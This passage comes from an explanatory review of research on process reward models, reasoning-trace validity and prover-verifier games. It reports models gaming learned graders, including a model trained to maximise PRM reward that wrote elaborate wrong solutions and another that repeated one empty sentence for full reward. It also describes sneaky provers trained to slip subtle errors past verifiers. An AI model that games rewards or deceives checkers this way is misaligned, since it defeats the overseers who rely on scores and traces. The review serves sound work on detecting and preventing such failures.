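| Numbers in the question changed | −0.45 | −0.85 |
| Question replaced with an unrelated one | −0.20 | −0.32 |

Both PRMs have 7 billion weights and give scores from 0 to 1. They passed the first part of the test because rewording hardly affected their scores. They were much less consistent when the reasoning was wrong. Skywork's scores fell by an average of only 0.20 when a solution about a man walking to work appeared under a question about the length of a rope. The paper's charts and averages conflict on which PRM handles mismatched solutions better, but both show that many of these solutions kept high scores.

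A high score isn't always a serious mistake here. If a solution adds a false assumption that makes no difference to the rest of it, a small penalty may be reasonable. A solution to the wrong question can also consist entirely of correct steps, so a grader that looks for false steps won't find any, even though the solution is useless to the person who asked.

Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, found that harmless changes can affect PRM scores more than the small averages for rewording suggest. They took 4,687 solutions to school and competition problems, many with planted errors, and added redundant steps, reordered steps that didn't depend on each other, or inserted confident phrases. None of these changes should affect whether the final answer is right. The table shows how closely each PRM's scores correlated with correct answers before the changes, and how far that correlation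 fell after each one.

| PRM | Correlation before | Drop with redundant steps | Drop with reordered steps | Drop with confident phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Skywork-o1 | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Confident phrases made little difference, so simply sounding confident doesn't seem to fool these graders. Structure mattered more, and each PRM had a different weakness. A fifth PRM's correlation was only 0.10 to begin with, so it had little room to fall.

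An average can also hide changes that a model in training could exploit. Reordering raised Math-Shepherd's score by only 0.02 on average, but 33% of the solutions gained more than a tenth of their original score. Some of these gains are trivial, since a rise from 0.05 to 0.06 counts, but a model that can try many versions of a solution will learn from the ones that gain. Human reviewers also found that reordering had spoiled about 11% of the reordered solutions they sampled. The researchers removed the faulty solutions they found, but some may have remained.

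### Training a model on step scores

Tiwari and colleagues then trained a small model, with 1.5 billion weights, to maximize its score from a PRM on problems from the 2024 AIME. The reward didn't depend on whether the final answer was right.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Skywork as the grader, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but accuracy never got above 3–4%. The model had learned to write elaborate solutions that scored highly but were nearly always wrong.

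To find out how much of the gain came from style, the researchers had the trained model answer problems from the 2025 AIME and then reworded its solutions without changing the mathematics. The average reward was 0.246 for the untrained model, 0.641 for the trained model, and 0.472 for the trained model's solutions after rewording. The part of the gain that disappeared with the original wording was

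$$\frac{0.641-0.472}{0.641-0.246}=\frac{0.169}{0.395}\approx 43\%$$

The other 57% remained after rewording, but that doesn't show that the model's reasoning improved. Almost none of the training answers were right, so the model had probably also learned to write kinds of mathematical content that earned credit from the grader without solving the problem.

The 43% may be slightly too high, because the researchers didn't reword the untrained model's solutions for comparison. If rewording lowers any solution's score by about 0.02, as it did for ordinary solutions with the larger Skywork model, the share due to style falls to about 38%. Training made wording matter much more, since rewording the trained model's solutions lowered their scores by 0.17. The two figures come from different sizes of Skywork, so they aren't exactly comparable, but an eightfold difference is hard to dismiss. A test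 on ordinary solutions would have suggested that wording hardly mattered.

Training with Qwen's PRM failed in a simpler way. Within 100 steps, the model was answering every problem with the same sentence, which cheerfully promised to solve it. The sentence contained no mathematics, and therefore no mathematical mistakes, and it received the full reward of 1.0 even though the model's accuracy was zero.

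The experiment made this kind of failure likely. AIME problems are very hard for such a small model, so it had few correct solutions to learn from and much more to gain by exploiting the grader. A stronger model or easier problems might have produced some real improvement as well. The experiment still shows that a model can find these weaknesses through ordinary training, without anyone trying to attack the grader.

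### Combining the scores for each step

Developers have to combine the step scores into one score for the solution, and each method has its own weakness. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the scores, Tiwari and colleagues used the lowest score for Qwen's PRM, and Shihab and colleagues analysed the average. In an invented example, a good step scores 0.9, a wrong step scores 0.2, and a sentence that says nothing new scores 0.95.

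| Solution | Average | Lowest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten good steps | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Nine good steps and one wrong | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| The same, plus ten redundant sentences | 0.89 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| One empty sentence | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Averaging lets redundant sentences hide most of the damage from a wrong step. Shihab and colleagues give the general rule. If a solution has k steps with an average score of r, and someone adds m steps with an average score of s, the solution's score changes by

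$$\frac{m}{k+m}\,(s-r)$$

Padding a solution therefore raises its score whenever the added steps score higher than the existing ones. Using the lowest step score or the product of the step scores prevents this, but under all three rules the empty sentence scores higher than a complete and correct solution.

This didn't matter in Lightman and colleagues' experiments, because the PRM only chose among real attempts and nothing rewarded the model for writing empty ones. It matters when the model can change what it writes in response to the score. The developer then needs to check separately that the solution reaches an answer and that the answer is right. If wrong and missing answers get no reward, the empty sentence gets none either.

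### Training graders on harder mistakes

Shihab and colleagues tried three simple defences on Math-Shepherd, with modest results. One flagged solutions whose scores were outside the usual range, but it caught almost nothing because the altered solutions had ordinary scores. A penalty for length helped against redundant steps but couldn't detect reordering. The best defence used the lower of two scores, one from the PRM and one from a second language model. It scored 0.72 at telling altered solutions from unaltered ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

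A more ambitious approach is to keep producing new mistakes for the grader to learn from. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) trained a process reward model (PRM) against a second model, which is trained to turn correct steps into wrong ones that the PRM will accept. The second model gets a reward of 1 if it succeeds, 0 if the PRM catches the mistake, and −1 if the step is still correct. The PRM gets 1 for each right judgment and −1 for each wrong one. Half of the PRM's training steps are correct, and the other half come from current and earlier versions of the second model, so that the PRM keeps catching older mistakes.

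The researchers used the finished PRM to guide other models by choosing among up to five candidates for each step of a solution. These models solved 3.4 percentage points more problems on average than with the best existing PRM method, and 5.3 points more on kinds of problem the PRM hadn't been trained on. With GPT-OSS-120B as the solver, accuracy on an olympiad test rose from 84.3% to 89.4%, while accuracy on the more familiar MATH problems stayed at about 91%.

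The averages may somewhat favor the paper's own method. For one solver, the paper gives the best rival method an average of 72.6%, but that method's scores on the separate tests imply about 80%, so the figure looks like a misprint. The researchers' check on whether an altered step was really wrong also has a weakness. They used a program that compares the step with the original solution on features such as numbers, names and the order of operations. The program could mark a correct step as wrong because it uses a different method, and the PRM might then learn to give unfamiliar methods low scores.

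Choosing among five candidates also optimizes for a PRM's scores much less strongly than training a model on them does. The experiment shows that training a PRM on harder mistakes makes it better at choosing among candidates, but not that a model trained to get high scores from it would become more accurate.

### Why a good grader can fail in training

Suppose a grader grades every answer correctly except one kind of wrong answer, which a model writes once in 10,000 attempts. If a developer compares the grader with human experts on 500 answers, there is a 95% chance that none of them is of this kind and the grader appears perfect. Even if one turns up, it will lower the measured accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

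Training gives the model far more attempts and rewards it each time it produces one of the rare answers that the grader wrongly accepts. Those answers then become more common, so a grader that was right 99.99% of the time can soon be wrong about most of the answers it grades. Choosing the best of 16 proofs, as Ma and colleagues did, is much safer because such an answer will appear among the 16 only about once in 600 problems.

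A trick that works on every problem is also easier for a model to learn than mathematics, because the model can reuse the same empty opening instead of finding a different solution for each problem. The risk is therefore greatest on hard problems, where honest attempts seldom earn a reward.

DeepSeek's success with written proofs shows that a learned grader can still be good enough to train on. But DeepSeek's grader had more safeguards than the ones in Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, including a second model that checked the faults the grader listed.

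The most effective fixes gave the grader something to compare the answer with, or trained it on examples of a mistake it had been missing. Giving o3 a correct solution and a marking scheme cut its average error in grading proofs by more than 40%. These are easy to obtain for competition problems, but nobody has them for an open problem. The examples of mistakes have to be updated as the model changes, because training will favour whatever mistakes the grader still accepts. Ideally, a developer would periodically collect the trained model's highest-scoring answers, have people mark a sample, and add the failures to the grader's training data.

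Keeping one check out of the reward is also important. Tiwari and colleagues saw that their model was failing because they compared its answers with the answer key, which the training never used. The reward alone showed steady improvement. For proofs, the separate check could be a small sample marked by human experts, or a proof assistant if the model can also write formal proofs. Another language model is cheaper but less independent, since two judges may share a weakness. Most of the judges that Zhao and colleagues tested passed at least some of the same empty replies, though different companies had built them.

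## Whether a well-formed reasoning trace is a valid one

A right answer can follow bad reasoning, as when a model wrote "there are 2 days in a day" and still found the right number of face masks. Someone who reads a trace to debug a model or learn a method needs the steps to be right too.

An answer is correct if it is true. A trace is valid if its steps correctly derive the answer, and *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends testing validity separately. A trace is faithful if it records how the model reached the answer. If a student remembers an answer and then writes out a proper derivation, the trace is valid but not faithful. A trace can also be faithful but invalid, as when a student makes two mistakes that cancel out and writes both down.

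### Word problems a program can check

Programs can't reliably check reasoning written in ordinary prose. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses iGSM, a generator of artificial grade-school problems that other researchers built to study how models learn to reason. The generator records which quantities depend on which, so a program can check every step of a trace against the problem. This method measures correctness and validity, but not faithfulness.

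In one problem, each manatee in a salt marsh has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the intestine). The number of manatees in the marsh is 3 more than the number of ilea in each manatee, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as there are manatees in the marsh. The problem also mentions walruses in an estuary, which don't affect the answer. The task is to find how many organs there are in the marsh.

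All arithmetic is modulo 23, which means dividing by 23 and keeping the remainder, so every quantity is between 0 and 22. The solution has five steps:

1. Ilea per manatee: w = 18.
2. Manatees in the marsh: A = 3 + w = 21.
3. Salivary glands per manatee: Q = A = 21.
4. Organs per manatee: m = Q + w = 21 + 18 = 39, which leaves 16.
5. Organs in the marsh: z = A × m = 21 × 16 = 336, which leaves 14.

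The program checks that each step uses only quantities the trace has already defined, and that these are exactly the quantities the new one depends on. It also checks that the arithmetic is correct modulo 23 and that the last step defines the quantity in the question.

Suppose a model writes m = A + w in step 4. The arithmetic is still 21 + 18 = 16, and the final answer is still 14, because A and Q are both 21. But A is the number of manatees, so the model has added manatees to ilea to get a number of organs. The step fails the dependency check, though a reader who checked only the arithmetic would find no error.

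Puduppully and colleagues trained a small model with 124 million weights from scratch on problems of up to 15 operations. Every training trace was valid and had no unnecessary steps. They then tested the model on 4,096 problems at each of several lengths. The last row of the table follows from their counts.

| | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
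| Right answers with an invalid trace | 0.5% | 7.5% | 31.6% |
| Share of those invalid traces with no fault in syntax or arithmetic | 95% | 78% | 51% |
| Chance that a trace is valid, given a right answer and no such fault | 99.5% | 94% | 81% |

On the longest problems, nearly a third of the right answers came with an invalid trace, and just over half of those invalid traces passed every check of syntax and arithmetic. When the answer was right and the trace passed these checks, the trace was still invalid about one time in five.

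Among traces that reach the right answer, every valid one passes the syntax and arithmetic checks, so the likelihood ratio for passing is 1 divided by the share of invalid traces that also pass. This ratio rises from 1.05 at 15 operations to 1.95 at 23, which makes good form better evidence on the harder problems, where more of the invalid traces fail the checks. But the odds that a trace is valid before it is checked fall much faster, from about 200 to 1 to about 2 to 1. Readers who learned to trust well-formed traces on familiar problems would mostly have been relying on the model's record on those problems.

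A trace that passes all four checks remains good evidence that its answer is correct. At 23 operations, 94% of the valid traces led to a right answer, compared with 32% of the invalid ones. Valid traces lead to wrong answers mainly because the program checks which quantities a step uses, but not how the step combines them.

### How wrong steps led to right answers

Of the 750 invalid traces with right answers on 23-operation problems, 352 could not be parsed, for example because they used an undefined symbol. Another 377 used the wrong quantities in some step. In 234 of these, the wrong quantity or the step's result happened to have the right value, as in the manatee example. In 119, the model later multiplied the wrong value by zero.

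Arithmetic modulo 23 makes both kinds of luck common. With only 23 possible values, two quantities are often equal, and about 15% of the problems have the answer 0. In ordinary arithmetic, more of these slips would make the answer wrong, so the 31.6% is probably too high for ordinary word problems, even if the model made as many bad steps.

The model was also weaker than the original one. In the iGSM study, 76.8% of the original model's solutions at 23 operations had both a right answer and a valid trace, compared with 39.7% here. Even if all the original model's other answers had been right, only about 23% of its right answers would have had invalid traces. Puduppully and colleagues doubled the length of training, but this raised their figure only to 41.3%.

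They also examined one reason the original researchers gave for thinking that the models plan. The models' solutions usually contained only the steps the question required, but so did the traces they were trained on. When Puduppully and colleagues instead trained a model on traces that worked out every quantity in the problem, the share of its traces without unnecessary steps at 15 operations fell from 99.9% to 40%.

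Another test kept the problem the same but changed the question. If the manatee question asked only for the salivary glands, a solver could stop at step 3. The usual model sometimes continued towards the answer to the old question. At 20 operations, the share of correct solutions with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%. The model therefore usually adapted to the new question, but the increase shows that a trace without unnecessary steps can come partly from patterns in the training data. Such a trace is weak evidence of how the model selected its steps.

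### Training on traces that make no sense

If a trace helps only because its steps are right, then training a model on nonsense traces should remove the benefit. Puduppully and colleagues tested this by training some models on traces from other problems. For other models, they scrambled the opening sentences of each trace into one block of randomly ordered words and numbers and left the rest intact. None of these models wrote a valid trace.

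| Training traces | Accuracy, up to 15 operations | Accuracy, exactly 15 | Accuracy, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% |
| Taken from other problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% |
| None, answer only | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% |

When asked how many bones a shark has, the model trained on traces from other problems wrote a short calculation about canned peas and broth, then gave the right answer, 11. When asked about the animals in a "newt nook", it wrote almost the same lines and again answered correctly.

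Its 82% is less impressive than it looks, because a model that wrote no trace did better. Both models succeeded almost entirely on short problems, which a network can apparently solve without writing anything down. On problems with 20 operations, they scored little more than the 15% a model could get by always answering 0. The traces about peas had the form of a derivation but didn't help with these problems.

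The scrambled traces did help. With 30% of the sentences scrambled, the model solved 75% of the 15-operation problems, three times as many as the model with no trace. In one solution, the scrambled block contains the numbers 22, 15, 14 and 13 but no readable calculation. The first readable sentence after it correctly uses 13 as the number of supermarkets on Wall Street. The model must have worked out that number before it wrote anything a reader could follow.

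Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, earlier found a larger effect in mazes. They trained models with about 380 million weights from scratch to find a path through a 30-by-30 grid. Each training trace recorded the steps of A*, a standard search method that keeps a list of cells to explore and picks the most promising one next. A program could replay a model's trace to check whether the steps followed the rules.

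Without traces, a model solved 10.0% of the mazes. With correct traces it solved 79.9%, and with traces from other mazes it solved 83.3%, although none of the traces it wrote was valid. For another style of maze, the figures were 89.1% with traces from other mazes and 56.2% with correct ones. The two papers share two authors, so they aren't fully independent, and nobody has established why irrelevant traces helped so much in mazes but not in word problems. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that their harder problems need a longer chain of calculations, each depending on the last.

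Valmeekam and colleagues mixed correct and irrelevant reasoning traces in the training data. A small share of irrelevant traces lowered accuracy, but accuracy recovered as that share approached 100%. They conclude that consistency in the training traces matters more than whether the traces fit the problem.

### Wrong numbers and broken order

Larger models arrive at this kind of training with a good deal of mathematical knowledge. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) started from a 32-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and trained it on 4,618 long traces written by another model. They then damaged the traces in different ways and repeated the training. These are the average scores on four sets of mathematics problems:

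| Training traces | Average score |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 56.7% |
| Correct | 66.3% |
| Ending in wrong answers | 63.1% |
| 50% of digits replaced at random | 64.2% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All steps in random order | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, leaving only the final written solution | 49.5% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

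Training on traces with wrong answers lowered scores by only about 3 points, whereas putting the steps in random order removed the whole benefit of training. The 3-point figure is uncertain because about three-quarters of the loss comes from three questions on the 2024 AIME. A trace that ends in a wrong answer may also be mostly right, so this comparison doesn't show that false steps are harmless. Training on traces with random digits is a better test, and the model tolerated a great deal of this damage until no reliable digits were left.

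Training on steps that were out of order led the model to begin more than 92% of its responses with a phrase such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", before it had written anything to reconsider. A model that can already do the mathematics can learn from a trace when to check a result or try another method. It can learn this from a trace with wrong digits, but not from one where the checking comes before the result.

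Li and colleagues scored only answers, so their experiment doesn't show how many of the resulting traces were valid. But together with the scrambled word problems, it suggests how a trace's form can help a model compute even if the text isn't true. A false trace still gives the model extra computation and a place for intermediate values, and an orderly layout helps it continue in a useful direction. The trace can help the model in these ways even if it would mislead a person who reads it literally.

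### When the answer depends on the trace

The same experiments also provide evidence that a trace's content matters. The model trained on valid traces solved 83% of the 20-operation word problems, compared with 17% for the model trained on irrelevant traces. Long calculations evidently need intermediate results from the right problem.

To find out whether a model uses what it writes, *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* proposes a measure called the causal importance of reasoning (CIR). The researchers cut off a trace of T tokens after each token in turn and make the model answer immediately. If p_k is the probability of its original answer after k tokens, and p_T is the probability after the whole trace, then

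$$\text{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}(p_k,p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the answer has a probability of 0.9 from the first token to the last, CIR is 0, because the answer was already this likely before the model wrote any reasoning. If the probability is 0.1 during the first half of the trace and 0.9 afterwards, JS is 0.53 bits for half of the cuts and 0 for the rest, so CIR is about 0.27.

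The researchers also measured the sufficiency of reasoning (SR). They removed the stated answer from each trace and asked a second model to follow the remaining steps, once with the question and once without it. SR is the share of traces for which the second model reached the same answer both times. A high score means the traces usually contain enough information to work from without the question.

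Neither measure tests validity, because a clear trace with a false step may be both important to a wrong answer and sufficient for it. CIR tests one part of faithfulness, which is whether the answer depends on the text. But a model might depend on text that doesn't describe its reasoning in a way readers could understand. The scrambled blocks would probably have a high CIR and a low SR.

The main experiment used RLVR to train Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle and calculation. CIR fell on 19 of them and SR on 17. On many tasks the model didn't need a trace. Where both measures ended below 0.15, a copy trained to answer immediately did about as well as the one that wrote out its reasoning. A small Llama model trained on one logic puzzle ended up writing only "reasoning process here", copied from the instructions.

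On the most difficult level of the MATH problems, however, training raised accuracy from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51, and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. On the 40 tasks, too, both measures rose reliably only where accuracy increased by more than 50 percentage points. Training for correct answers can therefore make traces more useful to a reader, at least when writing them makes the model much more accurate.

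The quality of the first traces also mattered. For eight tasks on which the traces had become nearly useless, the researchers trained the model on 64 worked traces from a stronger model before RLVR. SR was about 0.65 after RLVR, whereas it had fallen below 0.1 without this initial training.

### Reinforcement learning after bad examples

Those 64 traces came from a good teacher. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) tested what happens when the examples are wrong. They trained a model with 1 billion weights on corrupted GSM8K solutions. A program had inserted mistakes, such as dividing instead of multiplying, and carried each one through the later steps. The researchers tried 360 combinations of mistake, position and amount, and a version with no mistakes.

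A problem counted as solved if either of two attempts was right. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 43.6% when trained on correct solutions and an average of 13.8% when every solution was corrupted. Reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers then raised both scores to about 60%.

The examples didn't need to be full solutions either. Eight tiny examples, with lines such as "The sum of 655 and 115 is 26", were enough for the model to reach 69.3% after reinforcement learning, compared with 35.0% with no examples. Misra and colleagues conclude that examples mainly teach the form of a solution, and that reinforcement learning finds reasoning that works.

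Part of the gain over no examples may come from learning the answer format, because the grading program accepted an answer only after a particular marker. Format can't explain why eight wrong sums did better than thousands of correct solutions, which taught the same marker and scored 60.7%. Perhaps, as Misra and colleagues suggest, the full solutions made the model less likely to try other methods. But eight *correct* sums scored only 60.9%, so some of the difference between 61% and 69% could be due to chance.

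The recovery is encouraging for anyone worried about mistakes in training data, but it doesn't show that the model's traces became valid, because the researchers scored only its answers. In the maze experiments, Valmeekam and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to the model that had solved 56.2% of its mazes. Its accuracy rose to 89.1%, while the share of its correct solutions with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. In a model trained on another style of maze, validity stayed at about 97% to 98% as accuracy rose. Rewarding correct answers can therefore leave the validity of traces about the same or greatly reduce it.

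### Distance from the training data

Longer problems give a model more chances to make a mistake, but this accounts for little of the fall in validity in the word problems. If each operation carried the same risk at every length, going from 15 operations to 23 would raise the share of right answers with invalid traces from 0.5% to about 0.8%. The actual figure was 31.6%. Unlike the 15-operation problems, those with 23 operations were longer than any the model had seen.

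The mazes show a smaller effect of the same kind. One model trained on traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens wrote valid traces for 87.9% of the new mazes it solved within that range. For mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, the figure was 51.8%. If the risk of error per token had stayed the same, the extra length would have reduced it to about 78%.

Unfamiliar problems don't always have this effect, though. A model trained on cave-like mazes wrote valid traces for 81% of the cave-like mazes it solved, and for 85% to 93% of those it solved in each of four types it hadn't seen. Problems that need more steps than the model had practised seem to do more harm than an unfamiliar layout.

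A well-formed trace therefore deserves most trust when the problem needs no more steps than the model has a good record of handling. The trace is also more useful if the model needs to write the steps down, because otherwise the answer may not depend on them. The reader should also compare each step with the problem, since this comparison reveals the manatee error.

### What researchers know about large models

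The programs that checked these traces needed problems with a known structure, and the models they checked were very small by current standards. For large models, researchers have to rely on experts or other models to find the errors. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions to physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had each answered 79 questions in numbered steps. Of the 154 solutions with a right answer, 24 (16%) contained a false step.

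Yeadon and colleagues recorded the first false claim in a solution, whether or not the answer depended on it, so their count of 24 doesn't mean that 16% of the arguments were invalid. The count is also uncertain, because physicists and AI models reviewed the solutions separately and agreed 79% of the time on whether one contained an error. The researchers asked for numbered solutions, which may be tidier than the traces that models write before answering.

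Long traces often contain errors that don't matter, because models try ideas and abandon them. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) found that in traces from two open models, QwQ and DeepSeek R1, over 80% of the wrong steps led to no conclusion. A rule that one false step makes a trace invalid would reject many traces whose main argument is sound. The choice of standard can greatly change how many traces count as valid. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) counted the reasoning as flawed in 50% to 69% of the right answers from three models with 7 or 8 billion weights.

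Knowing the right answer doesn't seem to help a grader find a false step in a solution that reaches that answer. Yeadon and colleagues asked eight AI models to look for mistakes in physics solutions. Giving the models the correct answer raised the share of wrong-answer solutions they caught by 30 percentage points. It didn't raise the share they caught of solutions with a right answer and a false step, and may have lowered it.

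The researchers then told seven of the models that a solution's wrong answer was correct. The models flagged these solutions 66 points less often than when they had the true answer. They flagged sound solutions 58 points more often when given a false answer, and usually claimed to have found an error in the middle of the reasoning. The models were evidently comparing final answers more than checking steps.

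Nobody has yet run the word-problem experiment on a leading model. It would need new problems with a known structure, some within the range the model was trained on and others well beyond it. Ordinary arithmetic would be better than arithmetic modulo 23, because a wrong quantity would rarely give the right answer by luck. The checker should follow only the steps that lead to the answer, so that it doesn't count abandoned ideas as errors.

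A tool like *VeryTrace* (2026), which has a language model translate a trace into a form that a program can check, could do much of this checking. People would need to check a sample of the translations against the originals, because the translator could correct an invalid step or introduce an error into a valid one. To test faithfulness as well, researchers could change one number in the middle of a trace and see whether the model's answer changed as the derivation implied.

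Some of the materials for this test already exist. Puduppully and colleagues point out that GSM-Infinite, a set of generated problems for large models, includes the dependency records needed to check traces but scores only the final answers. Developers are in the best position to run the test, since they can see their models' full traces and know how long the training problems were.

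## Whether models can be trained to be checkable without losing accuracy

Finding a false step in a model's written reasoning can take an expert or a specially written program, so some researchers train models to write solutions that a weaker reader can check. Rewarding a model only for clear writing would teach it to write wrong answers clearly too. Prover-verifier games are meant to prevent this by having a model write clear but wrong solutions on purpose, so that the grader can learn to reject them.

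The name comes from interactive proofs, a branch of theoretical computer science in which a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a claim is true. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, applied the idea to language models at OpenAI. They wanted two properties. Completeness means that a helpful prover's solutions are right and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution that a prover of the same kind can write. Let V(x, z) be 1 if the verifier accepts solution z to problem x, and 0 if it rejects it. If h is the helpful prover, the conditions are:

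$$\text{Completeness: } h(x)\text{ is right and }V(x,h(x))=1\text{ for every }x$$

$$\text{Soundness: } V(x,z)=0\text{ for every }x\text{ and every wrong }z$$

No neural network meets these conditions perfectly, so the practical question is how much the verifier's acceptance should move a reader. The cautious answer is the likelihood ratio under the best available attack:

$$\text{LR}=\frac{P(V=1\mid\text{right solution})}{\max_{s}\;P(V=1\mid\text{wrong solution written by }s)}$$

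Here s ranges over all provers that might try to fool the verifier. Acceptance is good evidence only to the extent that the verifier rejects even the most convincing wrong solutions. Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of right solutions and 5% of ordinary mistakes, so that a right solution is 19 times as likely to be accepted as a wrong one. If a prover trained to fool the verifier can get 76% of its wrong solutions accepted, that ratio drops to 1.25.

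In the classical theory, the verifier is an algorithm that carries out every check exactly, so a guarantee can cover every possible prover. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes these guarantees from bounds on average error over a set of tasks. A trained verifier has neither by default, so researchers can only try the attacks they can think of and count the failures.

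### The game, round by round

Kirchner and colleagues used grade-school word problems with known answers. The helpful and sneaky provers were one GPT-4-family model with two sets of instructions, and in the main run the verifier had about a thousandth of its training computation. Each round went like this:

1. The verifier trained on a mixture of right and wrong solutions and learned to give the right ones higher scores.
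2. The prover trained by reinforcement learning against that verifier, sometimes in the helpful role and sometimes in the sneaky one.
3. The researchers added the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training data and began again with fresh copies of both models.

The prover's reward depended on v, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for attempts at the same problem.

| Solution and role | Score above average | Score average or below |
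|---|---|---|
| Right solution, helpful role | +v | −1 |
| Wrong solution, helpful role | −v | −1 |
| Wrong solution, sneaky role | +v | −1 |
| Right solution, sneaky role | −v | −1 |

In the early rounds, sneaky solutions often contained several obvious mistakes, but later ones were mostly sound, with one small flaw. In an example from round 3, two flatmates are painting 1,150 square feet, and a $50 gallon of paint covers 400. The solution adds up the areas and splits the bill correctly, but it gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the flatmates buy four gallons instead of three and pay $100 each instead of $75. A reader who checked the plan but not the division would accept it.

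As the rounds went on, the sneaky prover needed more training to find wrong solutions that scored as well as right ones. The researchers also attacked the verifiers with separately trained sneaky models. After the first round, none of these attacks succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's training computation. A verifier with a thousandth remained vulnerable until round 4.

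The reward in the table looks odd because it can penalise the helpful prover less for a wrong solution with a middling score than for a right solution with a poor one. Kirchner and colleagues also tried the more natural rule of putting correctness first and using the verifier's score only to rank the right solutions, but it worked worse. The helpful and sneaky solutions developed different styles, and a very small classifier could tell them apart throughout training. The researchers suspect that the verifier learned to recognise the styles instead of the mistakes. Under the reward in the table, the same kind of classifier did no better than chance by the last round. If they are right, the game makes the verifier's acceptance informative about correctness only when the wrong solutions have the same form as the right ones.

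### What people could check in 45 seconds

The researchers then gave 75 people 45 seconds to judge each solution and collected about 16,000 verdicts. They left out four people who did no better than chance.

For comparison, OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) trained another copy of the prover only to get the right answer. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. People checking these solutions made nearly twice as many errors as they did on solutions from less heavily trained versions. Their accuracy fell most on problems the model couldn't reliably solve, where checking is most useful.

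People judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately over successive rounds. By the end, they could judge them about as well as those of the starting model, which had learned from human-written mathematics, even though the helpful prover was much more accurate. But the helpful prover had gained only half as much accuracy as the copy trained for correctness alone, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax.

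There is weaker evidence that people found the sneaky solutions harder to judge as training went on. It comes from a pilot with ten people who saw solutions from the training rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected the results.

The main limits are that the grade-school problems were easy, with fairly standard solutions, and that every reward in the game depends on knowing the correct final answer. It is also uncertain how much accuracy a model loses when it is trained to be checkable. The prover could only work through a problem in its visible solution, so rewarding readable solutions also restricted how it could think. Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could do the thinking and another could write up the result.

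### A solver and a translator

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) tried to make solutions checkable without losing accuracy. They trained a solver only to get right answers, then stopped training it. A second model, the translator, read each problem and the solver's solution and wrote a version for the verifier to check.

The translator got a penalty whenever its final answer differed from the solver's. When the answers matched, its reward depended on the verifier's score, much as in the original game. A sneaky translator, given the correct answer so that it could avoid it, wrote convincing solutions that ended in a different one. On 1,024 test problems, the accuracy was:

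| System | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it lost almost no accuracy. The 22.3% probably exaggerates its advantage over the ordinary game, though. The ordinary game's prover had to write a checkable solution straight away, while the translator could read a finished solution first, and Kim and Lee say this may have been another main cause of the gap. Their version of the ordinary game also kept only about 27% of the gain from training for correctness, compared with half in the original experiment, which used much stronger models.

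A translator can keep the solver's answer but drop part of its reasoning. In one test problem, people borrowed 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total. The solver worked out 3 × 42 = 126 and then 42 + 126 = 168. The first version of the translator kept both steps. After eight rounds, it listed yesterday's 42 books, calculated today's 126, and then gave the answer as 168 without showing the addition. By then, the sneaky translator wrote the same first two steps but gave the answer as 126.

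The two solutions differ mainly in the last number, and the wrong number follows more naturally from what comes before it. Kim and Lee describe the shorter honest version as getting straight to the point. A reader who already knows how to solve the problem will see that it is right, but the missing addition makes it harder for anyone else to check. This is only one example, and Kim and Lee ran no test with people, so their results show that a translator can keep accuracy but not that it makes solutions more legible.

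Another difficulty is that the solver got 43% of the problems wrong, and the translator had to write up those answers clearly too. The translator's reward discouraged it from making them as convincing as possible, but a faithful translation of a wrong answer is still wrong. It helps the reader only if the clearer layout makes the mistake easier to see.

### Rewarding reasoning that another model can use

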